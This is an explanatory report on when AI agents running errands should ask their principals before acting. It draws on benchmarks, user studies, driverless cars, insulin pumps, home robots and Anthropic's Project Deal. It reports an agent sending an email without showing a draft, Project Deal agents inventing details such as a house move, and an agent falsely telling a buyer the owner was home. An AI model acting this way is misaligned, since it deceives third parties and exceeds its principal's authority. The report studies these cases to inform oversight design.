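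*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list what the user might want and assign a probability to each possibility. The model then simulates possible answers to a question and calculates how much the answer would improve its final choice on average. It asks the most useful question if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. In the shopping test, they removed details from requests, shortening an order for a red T-shirt of a certain brand and size to "buy a t-shirt". The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is good evidence that weighing the benefit of a question against a penalty for asking it works better than asking a fixed number of questions. But they set the penalty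 for each question themselves, and in the guessing and diagnosis tests they also fixed the stakes, at 1 point for guessing the animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis. A household agent would have to estimate the stakes as well. Tomašev and colleagues say that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An overconfident agent underestimates p, so it will act when it should have asked.

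### Rare disasters and losses to other people

Averages are a poor guide to rare and extreme losses. Suppose an agent can unlock the door so that a courier can leave a parcel inside, and that the chance of a burglary is 1 in 100,000 and the loss would be $50,000 (these figures are again invented). With q at 0.8, asking prevents an average loss of $0.40, which is less than the $0.50 cost of the interruption, so the agent should unlock the door without asking. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, asking prevents an average loss of $4, and the agent should ask.

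No household could find out which figure is right, because it would take about 30,000 deliveries without a burglary to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The average also does not show how losses are distributed. At the lower rate, a company whose agents unlock a million doors can expect ten burglaries and can insure against them, but an uninsured family that loses $50,000 cannot spread that loss over 100,000 deliveries.

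For such cases, it makes sense to require the agent to ask the user, whatever the calculation gives. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should confirm the steps of a long task, but takes only time into account. It recommends future research on mandatory checkpoints that would apply to high-stakes actions regardless of the system's estimated accuracy. Tomašev and colleagues similarly call for "safety floors", verification steps that nobody may skip to save time, for matters such as payments and health data.

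Requiring an agent to ask permission can be dangerous when nobody answers. If a householder has collapsed inside and paramedics are at the door, the householder could die while the agent waits for permission to unlock it. An agent that must ask permission therefore needs a fallback for when it gets no reply, such as ringing a neighbour who has a key. Makers of household machines and vehicles have had to solve the same problem.

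The rule has another gap when the loss falls on someone other than the principal. If L includes only the principal's losses, the robot mower may start at six every Sunday. Adding the neighbours' lost sleep to L helps, but asking the owner may still achieve little, because an owner who sleeps on the quiet side of the house might say yes. Then q, the chance that asking catches the error, is close to zero. The product is also close to zero, so under the simplified rule the agent goes ahead even if the harm is large.

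The short formula gives this wrong result because it compares only acting with asking. Horvitz's full method also allows the program to do nothing. An agent needs that option, as well as the option of a less harmful act, such as mowing at ten.

### Whether agents ask when they should

An agent could have a sound rule and still not follow it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Ten language models chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. The scenarios include 48 pairs designed to differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder. In the first scenario the agent would move a picture to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, and in the second it would delete the picture permanently.

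The models responded to some of the properties that matter. Making an action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which they acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to most models. Pochampally warns that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, so these figures are rough.

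More worryingly, all ten models in Pochampally's study asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging a description of it. They carried out the tasks with simulated tools and could stop to ask at any point. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but put a question to the user in only 4.2% of its tasks. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the instructions mentioned permission. Even so, an agent that gives sensible answers about when it would ask may not behave that way on an errand.

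The three models that Pochampally tested did much better with explicit rules, and were right at least 97% of the time when a written policy settled whether to act or ask. The tests used artificial cases and a small set of retail decisions, so they don't show how an agent would perform over a long errand. They do suggest that someone who always wants to be asked before their address is given out should write that down, rather than rely on the agent to judge from the likely loss whether to ask.

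### What people want to decide themselves

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), which predates current agents, reports a survey about 100 tasks drawn from academic papers, popular media and everyday life. Respondents had little desire for full AI control and strongly preferred arrangements in which a person leads and the machine assists. Of the four factors in the survey, trust was most closely linked to how much people would delegate.

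*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) covers a similar range with 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from recipe searches and travel bookings to suggested diagnoses and support in emotional distress. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, so the survey can show whether the same person would delegate travel but not health. Both surveys measure what people expect to want, and many respondents may never have had an agent act for them.

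In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched people use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, send emails and execute commands. They recruited 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech from 64 students who had answered a screening survey. In that survey, 42% were comfortable sharing control with a system, 33% preferred mostly manual control, and only 6% wanted to delegate fully. All 20 participants had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable.

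Each session lasted about 45 minutes and used made-up documents and a test email account. The students completed five tasks and rated each on several scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for how well the agent did, how much they trusted it and how strongly they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
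| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to approve the email more than any other task, and the difference from each of the other tasks was statistically significant. OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students objected to that in their written comments. One admitted having told the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused, because there might have been something to add or leave out. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". People accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their authorisation. A milder version appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised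 that the agent had saved a file they had not asked for.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an act is irreversible and visible to others, but not when the stakes alone are high. Their evidence about stakes is weak because in the submission check, which had the highest stakes, the agent only recommended a file and the students decided whether to submit it. The researchers also acknowledge that the email and the submission check differed in several ways at once.

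Other limits apply to the whole study. The students were few, young and technically skilled. They all did the tasks in the same order and used a single agent, which sends emails without a preview. The agent also performed worst on the email task, so some of the discomfort may have been about the email's quality. Still, the objection to the unseen email is hard to dismiss, because every student raised it even though they knew the email was going to a test account.

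Delegation regret also reveals something missing from the ask-or-act rule, which counts only the losses from wrong choices. A student who regrets a good email has suffered no such loss. One remedy is to add a term, v, for what the principal would pay to make the choice personally, so that the agent asks when

q × p × L × (1 − r) + v > c

For detergent, v is zero for almost everyone. For a sister's wedding present, it might be $10, and if asking costs $2, the agent should ask even if its taste is faultless. The calculation therefore accounts for Valente's identity-laden choices without banning their delegation, since a person who doesn't care about choosing presents can set v at zero.

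### The argument against full autonomy

All of this assumes that the right amount of freedom for an agent varies from task to task. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that one level of freedom is wrong for every task. The four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They distinguish five levels of control:

1. The model only produces text.
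2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model picks a tool and decides how to use it.
4. The model runs a series of steps and decides when to continue.
5. The model writes and runs new code.

They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

Mitchell and colleagues start from the fact that language models are unreliable: they produce false statements and give inconsistent answers. In a system that takes many steps, one error can lead to others. Each level of autonomy also removes a point at which a person could have intervened. Up to the fourth level, developers still control which code the agent can use and can block dangerous connections. An agent that writes its own code could get round those barriers. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing and news reports to see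 how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as the range of help an agent can give, but they found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. They therefore favour semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

One argument for human judgment rests on a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. The example is less helpful for errands, because someone who receives an approval prompt on a phone often has only the agent's own account of what is happening and no independent evidence to check it against.

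The best argument against requiring human control is that it can do more harm than good. If an agent has to wait for permission to call a plumber, water keeps spreading across the floor. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have "just the right level of autonomy" for each task, with suitable safeguards, which allows them much freedom in decisions about detergent and very little in decisions about medicine. A defender of agents can also point out that writing code is a poor sign of how dangerous an agent is. An agent that writes a short program to compare grocery prices reaches the fifth level on the list, but it can do little harm without access to a bank card. An agent at the fourth level with unlimited use of the card could empty the account without writing any code.

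The reply answers any general objection to letting agents act alone, but Mitchell and colleagues do not make that objection. Their definition depends on whether the agent can exceed its constraints, and the detergent order is safe partly because the agent cannot raise its own spending limit. They also warn that individually safe actions can combine to cause harm, a danger that judging each task separately would miss. To arrange a pickup, an agent might reasonably tell a buyer that the family is away until Sunday. A week earlier, it may have given the same buyer the address with the owner's approval. A stranger now knows which house is empty and for how long. Preventing that requires a limit on the total information any one outsider can learn, and the limit must be set where the agent cannot change it.

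## What do driverless cars, insulin pumps and household robots show?

An agent that must ask before acting needs something safe to do when nobody answers. The makers of driverless cars and automated insulin pumps had to solve this problem early, because a passenger may be asleep, and so may a person with diabetes when their blood sugar falls. Both people are present, but a machine makes the decision for them. A household robot may also work while its owner is out. Cars and pumps run on specialised software, so their performance is weak evidence of how well a language model would handle an errand. But they have been used for years, and researchers have compared their results with those of people who drive or dose insulin themselves.

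### Where a driverless car may go, and how it stops

Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from SAE International, a standards organisation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, describes Levels 2 to 5 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, the driver has to stay alert the whole time. At Level 3, the car can drive without constant supervision in some conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere, but none exists yet.

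Waymo's Level 4 taxis operate in 11 American cities on routes that the company has mapped, according to The Straits Times' *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*. Engineers call such limits the operational design domain, and they can also exclude certain roads, speeds or weather. The passenger chooses a destination inside the area, and the software makes every driving decision.

When a Level 4 car can't continue, its fallback is to stop somewhere safe, because it can't rely on the passenger to drive. This works less well at a junction than at the side of a quiet street, and a fallback that is safe for one car can cause trouble when a whole fleet uses it at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treated the dark junctions as four-way stops, the standard procedure, but clusters of its cars idled there, as Thubron recounts in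 *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. In 2026 a string of cars run by the Chinese company Baidu stalled in central China and left passengers stranded.

Remote staff help a driverless car when its software is unsure. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped behind a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

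The car had stopped correctly and sent the right question to a remote assistant, but it then made a mistake because the assistant, more than a thousand miles away, gave the wrong answer. Anyone standing at the kerb could have seen the right one. Remote assistance adds the judgment of a person who is not at the scene.

### What British law asks of the person in the car

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out what a person must still do when a car drives itself. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a car must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the car's equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately, so a car that is safe only because someone watches it fails. The government applies the test to particular places and circumstances, so the same car might pass on motorways and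 fail in city centres. Each authorisation must specify those places and circumstances, how the self-driving feature switches on and off, and whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge".

A user-in-charge is someone in the car who is in a position to control it while the authorised feature drives. If the car runs a red light, they commit no offence, because Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, gives them immunity for the way the car drives. In most other respects the law still treats them as the driver. The immunity does not cover their own condition or qualifications, so they can't be drunk or unlicensed. They are also responsible for paying tolls and for where they park, and they must not set off in a car that is obviously dangerous. They keep these duties even if they climb into the back seat while the feature is on.

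The car may also prompt the user-in-charge to take over. The Act calls this a transition demand, and the government must set rules on how it works. The user-in-charge must be able to perceive the demand, even if they have a disability, and must have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and give a second alert when the time runs out. If the person still does not take over, the car must deal with that safely.

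The person's immunity normally ends when the transition period does, but it continues for an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with the person's failure to respond. For example, if the user-in-charge has fainted and the car swerves into a cyclist instead of coming to a safe stop, the law would not treat the swerve as the user-in-charge's driving offence.

Most approval prompts on a phone have nothing like this procedure. The user may never notice the prompt, and the agent's maker does not have to say how long the agent will wait or what it will do afterwards.

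For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. An "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the same company as the operator, has general responsibility for making sure that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The Act makes it an offence to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless the car has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car kills someone. A passenger who could not reasonably have known that the operator had no licence has a defence.

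Most of this is not yet in force. Jones Day, in *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026), expects the full regime to start in late 2027. The government brought forward only the part on permits for passenger services, which took effect on 15 May 2026. When Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they used the older private hire rules. These require a licensed driver behind the wheel who is ready to intervene and legally responsible for the whole journey. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, found that no operator had completed the first stage of the new permit process in London.

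### How the crash comparisons were made

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to the end of January 2025. It compares the cars' crash rates with the rates of police-reported crashes for human drivers of similar vehicles, on similar types of road, in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployment or suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Injury crashes of this type were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than for human drivers.

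Waymo has since updated the figures on its website to cover 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. For serious injuries, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo estimates how many injury crashes people never report to the police. The company acknowledges that no perfect comparison is available.

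The IIHS published an independent check in July 2026, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported. They included a crash if an airbag went off, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes, or about 1.3 per million miles, which was 68% fewer than human drivers had. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

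Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which does not require mileage but cannot show how often the cars crash.

The baseline is also the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. British law requires the government's safety principles to aim higher, for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers. A car could be safer than the average American driver and still not meet that standard. The results come from American cities, and in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that they would carry over to London's complex roads.

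Finally, crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. It had reported no collisions, so the comparisons would not include these incidents. On 6 November 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* puts the number of cars at 2,895 and notes that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. The Austin car that received the wrong answer also passed a bus after that date.

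Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Earlier that year, on 23 January, one of its cars struck a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. By Waymo's account, the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph, and a peer-reviewed model indicated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The crash comparisons make that claim plausible in general, but they can't show what a human driver would have done on that street.

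### How an insulin pump decides on a dose

In type 1 diabetes, the body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose in the blood. Too little insulin lets glucose climb, and too much can cause a dangerous low within hours. An automated system adjusts the dose day and night:

1. **Reading.** A sensor on the body measures glucose every few minutes and sends the result to a phone or pump.
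2. **Forecast.** An algorithm estimates where glucose is heading, using recent readings and the insulin that is still active.
3. **Dose.** The algorithm chooses how much insulin to give, the pump delivers it, and the cycle starts again with the next reading.
4. **Alarm.** The device alerts the wearer if glucose becomes too low or too high, or if readings stop arriving. Without readings, many systems return to a background dose that the wearer and clinician have set in advance.

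One such system, CamAPS HX, uses a method called model predictive control, according to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*. In a textbook version of the method, the algorithm looks several steps ahead and chooses the doses that minimise

Σ (ĝₖ − g*)² + λ Σ (uₖ − u₀)², with every uₖ ≥ 0

Here ĝₖ is the glucose level forecast for step k, g* is the target, uₖ is the dose at that step and u₀ is the usual background dose. λ controls how strongly the algorithm avoids large departures from the usual dose. The pump gives only the first dose in the plan. The algorithm then recalculates the plan with the next reading, so it can correct a bad forecast within minutes.

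No dose can be negative because a pump cannot remove insulin it has already given. It can only give less or none, and a standard pump cannot supply sugar, so a wearer who has received too much insulin has to eat or drink something sweet. Unlike a car, which can stay parked, a pump cannot stay off because the wearer's glucose would rise, so its fallback must keep some insulin flowing.

Even with a fully automatic system, the wearer has to replace sensors, refill the pump, keep the phone charged and respond to alarms. CamAPS HX also has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" settings that make the algorithm temporarily more or less aggressive. Most commercial systems are "hybrid" systems, which adjust the background dose automatically but also need the wearer to announce meals and estimate the carbohydrate in them. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, notes that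 people often estimate wrongly or forget. Meals are difficult to automate because food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it, so by the time the sensor detects a meal, the best moment for the dose has passed.

That review also describes an early plan to automate insulin dosing in stages. The software would at first only suspend insulin when glucose was low, and would later control more of the dosing. It would suit AI agents too if developers let them stop a process before giving them more control over it.

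### What the insulin trials found

*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a Cambridge group's randomised trial of CamAPS HX, an automated insulin delivery system. The 26 participants had type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin, and needed dialysis. Their average age was 68. Each used the automated system for 20 days and conventional insulin treatment for 20 days, in random order. The main measure was "time in range", the share of the day that glucose is between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L.

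Participants spent 52.8% of the time in range with the automated system, compared with 37.7% on conventional therapy. The difference of 15.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 22.2) amounts to about three and a half extra hours a day. They also spent slightly less time with glucose too low, 0.1% against 0.2%. One participant had a severe low during the automated period, but the algorithm was not running at the time.

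The machine did better than the alternative, but glucose was still out of range for nearly half the day. The comparison also favoured the machine, because participants on conventional therapy wore a sensor whose readings they could not see. The trial therefore cannot separate the benefit of automatic dosing from the benefit of using continuous readings at all. The trial was also small, but other evidence supports its result. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found an average gain of 22 percentage points.

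Researchers have also tested whether people with type 1 diabetes can stop announcing meals. *Fully closed-loop systems* summarises the Pancreas4ALL study, in which 16 adolescents at a residential camp used a locked version of AAPS, an open-source insulin program. They spent three days entering exact amounts of carbohydrate, three days announcing meals without exact amounts and three days announcing nothing, in random order. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three modes, with no serious adverse events. The results are encouraging, but the study was too small and short to show that the modes are equally good, and teenagers at a supervised camp have help nearby if something goes wrong.

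A larger trial, COYOTE, should provide firmer evidence about using a system without meal announcements in type 2 diabetes. The trial is designed to include 244 adults and last 26 weeks, according to its protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*. Its main measure is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous few months.

### Who is operating the household robot?

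NEO is a humanoid robot for the home from the Californian company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X advertises it for chores such as folding laundry and unloading the dishwasher. When The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO at the company's headquarters in October 2025, a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled everything it did, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which the robot, also under human control, took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

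1X openly sells remote operation of NEO as a feature called Expert Mode. If NEO can't do a job on its own, the owner books a session with a 1X employee in the United States and gives that person access to the robot by voice command or phone. The employee sees the home, and anyone in it, through NEO's cameras and guides the robot through the task. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while someone else is in control. Owners can also use a headset to operate NEO themselves from anywhere. 1X trains the robot's software on these sessions so that it should need less help next time.

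1X says that NEO will work autonomously by default, using an AI model called Redwood. SMARTmania reports that the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic tasks alone, and that cooking will be blocked at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example of a basic task and suggests that anything longer than 30 seconds is probably too much. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has predicted that NEO will do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, tells customers that its robots will need remote operation for most tasks. In *Home robots can already walk* (July 2026), Vargas praised NEO's sense of touch and control of force but considered its autonomy too unreliable for everyday chores.

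The percentage of a robot's work that is autonomous means little unless readers know whether it is measured by tasks, time or something else. Suppose a robot opens nine doors by itself, taking 20 seconds over each, and then needs a remote operator for an hour of tidying. It has done 90% of its tasks autonomously, but those tasks took only about 5% of its working time.

For now, an owner who goes out and leaves NEO to do the housework is often delegating to a stranger who controls the robot remotely with a headset. Housework done this way is poor evidence that a machine can run a home unattended, though the arrangement may be acceptable, since people also give cleaners a key.

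### Four conditions, and an errand that lacks them

Driverless cars and insulin systems work unattended under four conditions: a measurable goal, a limited setting, a safe fallback, and approval from an outside body before use. The table compares them with NEO and with an open-ended errand such as the sale of Matt Robb's keyboard.

| Condition | Driverless car | Insulin system | NEO | Open-ended errand |
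|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Arrive without a crash or traffic offence | Keep glucose in range | Clear for folding a shirt, vague for tidying a room | Price is measurable, a satisfactory sale is not |
| Bounded setting | Mapped streets | One body and one drug | One home, with areas the owner can close off | Any shop, website or stranger |
| Safe fallback | Stop | Alarm and a preset dose | Wait for a remote operator | Do nothing, unless other people already rely on the agent |
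| Outside approval | Authorisation in Britain, a mixture of rules in the US | Medical device approval | None for how well it does chores | None in most cases |

The approval condition varies the most. British law requires permission before driverless cars go on the road, and in Lightwood's written statement *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), the government promised an independent safety assessment of passenger services. In the United States, the federal regulator acts mainly after the cars are on the road, through crash reports and recalls, although California also requires permits. People with diabetes have installed open-source programs such as AAPS without waiting for a regulator. Outside approval therefore isn't strictly necessary for good results, but without it the user has to judge whether a system is safe.

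NEO's weak point is its fallback. A two-legged robot that loses control can fall over, as a Tesla robot did on camera in December 2025, apparently because its remote operator had disconnected. NEO can safely wait for an operator while standing beside a pile of laundry, but waiting is less safe while it is carrying a full tray down the stairs.

The keyboard sale met none of the four conditions. Muse could measure the price, but Robb also cared about who came to his home and when. Any buyer could write to him in the chat, and no American regulator had to approve Muse before its launch. Until Muse accepted an offer, it could have stopped at any time without inconveniencing anyone. Once the buyer was on his way, silence would have left him standing outside, and the false message that Robb was there made things worse. A safe fallback at that stage would have been to tell the buyer truthfully that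 nobody could confirm the sale and that he should not come.

Designers and users can narrow many errands enough to meet most of the conditions. An agent that may reorder one brand of detergent from one shop, for no more than $20, has a measurable goal and a bounded setting, and it can leave the order in the cart if anything looks odd. How much of the task they fix beforehand matters more than whether the software drives a car, controls a pump or runs errands.

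### Where the comparison fails

It could be unfair to hold agents that run errands to the standards of machines that can kill. An agent that had to meet all four conditions would be useless for small jobs that are easy to undo, such as buying detergent. This objection is weaker when the agent gives out a home address or unlocks a door.

Evidence of reliability is also easier to gather for cars and pumps than for agents that run errands. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer. Waymo could collect that much evidence because miles of city driving are similar enough to count together. A keyboard sale, a dinner order and a vet's appointment have much less in common, so an agent's success at one is weak evidence of its error rate at the others.

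How well an agent performs also depends on the motives of the people it deals with. Most pedestrians don't try to deceive a driverless car, and an insulin pump responds to glucose levels, which involve no motives. But a buyer on Marketplace saves money by persuading the agent to accept less, and a thief gains by learning when the house is empty. An agent that makes few errors with honest buyers may do badly against someone looking for its weaknesses.

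A company can also build the goal into these machines, because nearly every passenger wants to arrive uninjured and doctors can recommend a similar glucose range to most people with diabetes. But two people selling the same keyboard may want different things. One would take $10 to be rid of it tonight, while the other would rather wait a month than have a stranger come to the door after dark. No sensor can measure these preferences, and the sellers may never have put them into words.

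## How well can an agent judge what an absent person would want?

An agent on an errand usually has to infer some of what its principal wants from the little the principal has said. In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings after one short conversation with each owner, which gives some evidence of how much an agent can infer from such a conversation. Much older research on relatives who make decisions for patients too ill to speak gives more evidence about judging what another person would want.

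### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in the company's San Francisco office, where AI agents bargained for 69 employees who had volunteered. Each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent. It gave each person a $100 budget, which it paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

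The agents then traded in Slack, the office chat system. They listed more than 500 items, made offers and haggled in ordinary language, but could not consult their principals. On the scale of presence described earlier, the employees had approved only limits. The agents struck 186 deals, totaling just over $4,000. The employees then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

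Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once to see whether a stronger model would get better deals. Claude Opus 4.5 was its most capable model at the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was its smallest.

| Run | Model behind each agent | Could employees watch? | Did goods change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, at random | No | No |
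| D | Opus for everyone | No | No |

Employees did not know which run was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the averages may overstate Opus's advantage in bargaining if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

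The employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, but it showed no sign that people recognised the worse prices as unfair.

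Opus was clearly better at bargaining, but the experiment did not establish that it was better at judging what people wanted. One employee, Mark, asked his agent to be friendly because the other traders were his colleagues and he did not want to seem like a haggler. Another, Brian, told his to start with very low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, after accounting for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. But Mark's success depended on what his colleagues thought of him, which the published results do not cover.

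In the best-known purchase, an agent bought one employee exactly the snowboard he already owned, which he discovered when the employees gathered to exchange their goods. Anthropic called it "uncanny" that Claude had matched his preferences so precisely on so little information. The agent had identified a board he liked, but people rarely need two of the same board. It did not know that he already owned one, which he could have told it in a few words if the interview had covered what he already had.

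Agents also filled gaps with made-up details. One offered a free day with its principal's dog, and in the long exchange that followed, an agent invented an excuse for a delay, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic gives such inventions as a reason not to run a similar system outside an experiment without further safeguards.

The participants were pleased overall, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers from an AI company, trading small things with colleagues they would see again, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. Strangers on Facebook Marketplace have more reason to deceive an agent. No run had people trade for themselves, so we don't know whether the agents chose better or worse than the participants would have. Anthropic says that letting agents close deals without checking back is not how it thinks they should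 be deployed.

### Reading an instruction as the principal means it

Human agents have always had to work from incomplete instructions. In *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014), the law professor Deborah DeMott discusses how they should interpret them. She led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law. A human agent is a fiduciary, meaning they must act loyally for another person, the principal. The agent therefore has to read an instruction as they reasonably believe the principal wants it read. The principal's wishes at the time the agent acts are the ones that count, and these may differ from their wishes when they gave the instruction.

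Suppose a man asks a friend on Monday to buy him a certain model of snowboard if one comes up for under $100. On Wednesday the friend finds one for $80, but she has since seen the same model in his hallway. His instruction still literally covers the purchase, but she can no longer reasonably believe that he wants her to make it, so she should call him or not buy the board.

This duty does not allow her to replace his wishes with better ones. If he wants to sell his old board to a neighbour for half its value, she should sell it at that price. The duty also does not require her to be right. If she had never seen his hallway, buying the second board would have been a reasonable mistake.

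The law does not impose this duty on an AI agent, which is not a person, but designers can use it as a standard. Before a final step, the agent could compare its instruction with everything it has learned since receiving it. The standard also applies to Matt Robb's permission to message buyers. A friend with the same permission would hardly have thought it covered telling a buyer that Robb was at the door when he was not.

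### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

Some absent people can be reached by phone, but doctors treating someone in a coma can't ask the patient, so they usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative. In many places the surrogate has to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided rather than as the surrogate thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this idea into a factual question, what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if they were able to, and a moral claim, that others ought to make that choice. Under this standard, a son who would want every possible treatment for himself should still refuse dialysis for his mother if she would have refused it.

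*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. Researchers described hypothetical illnesses to people who could still decide for themselves and asked which treatments they would want. They separately asked each person's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy.

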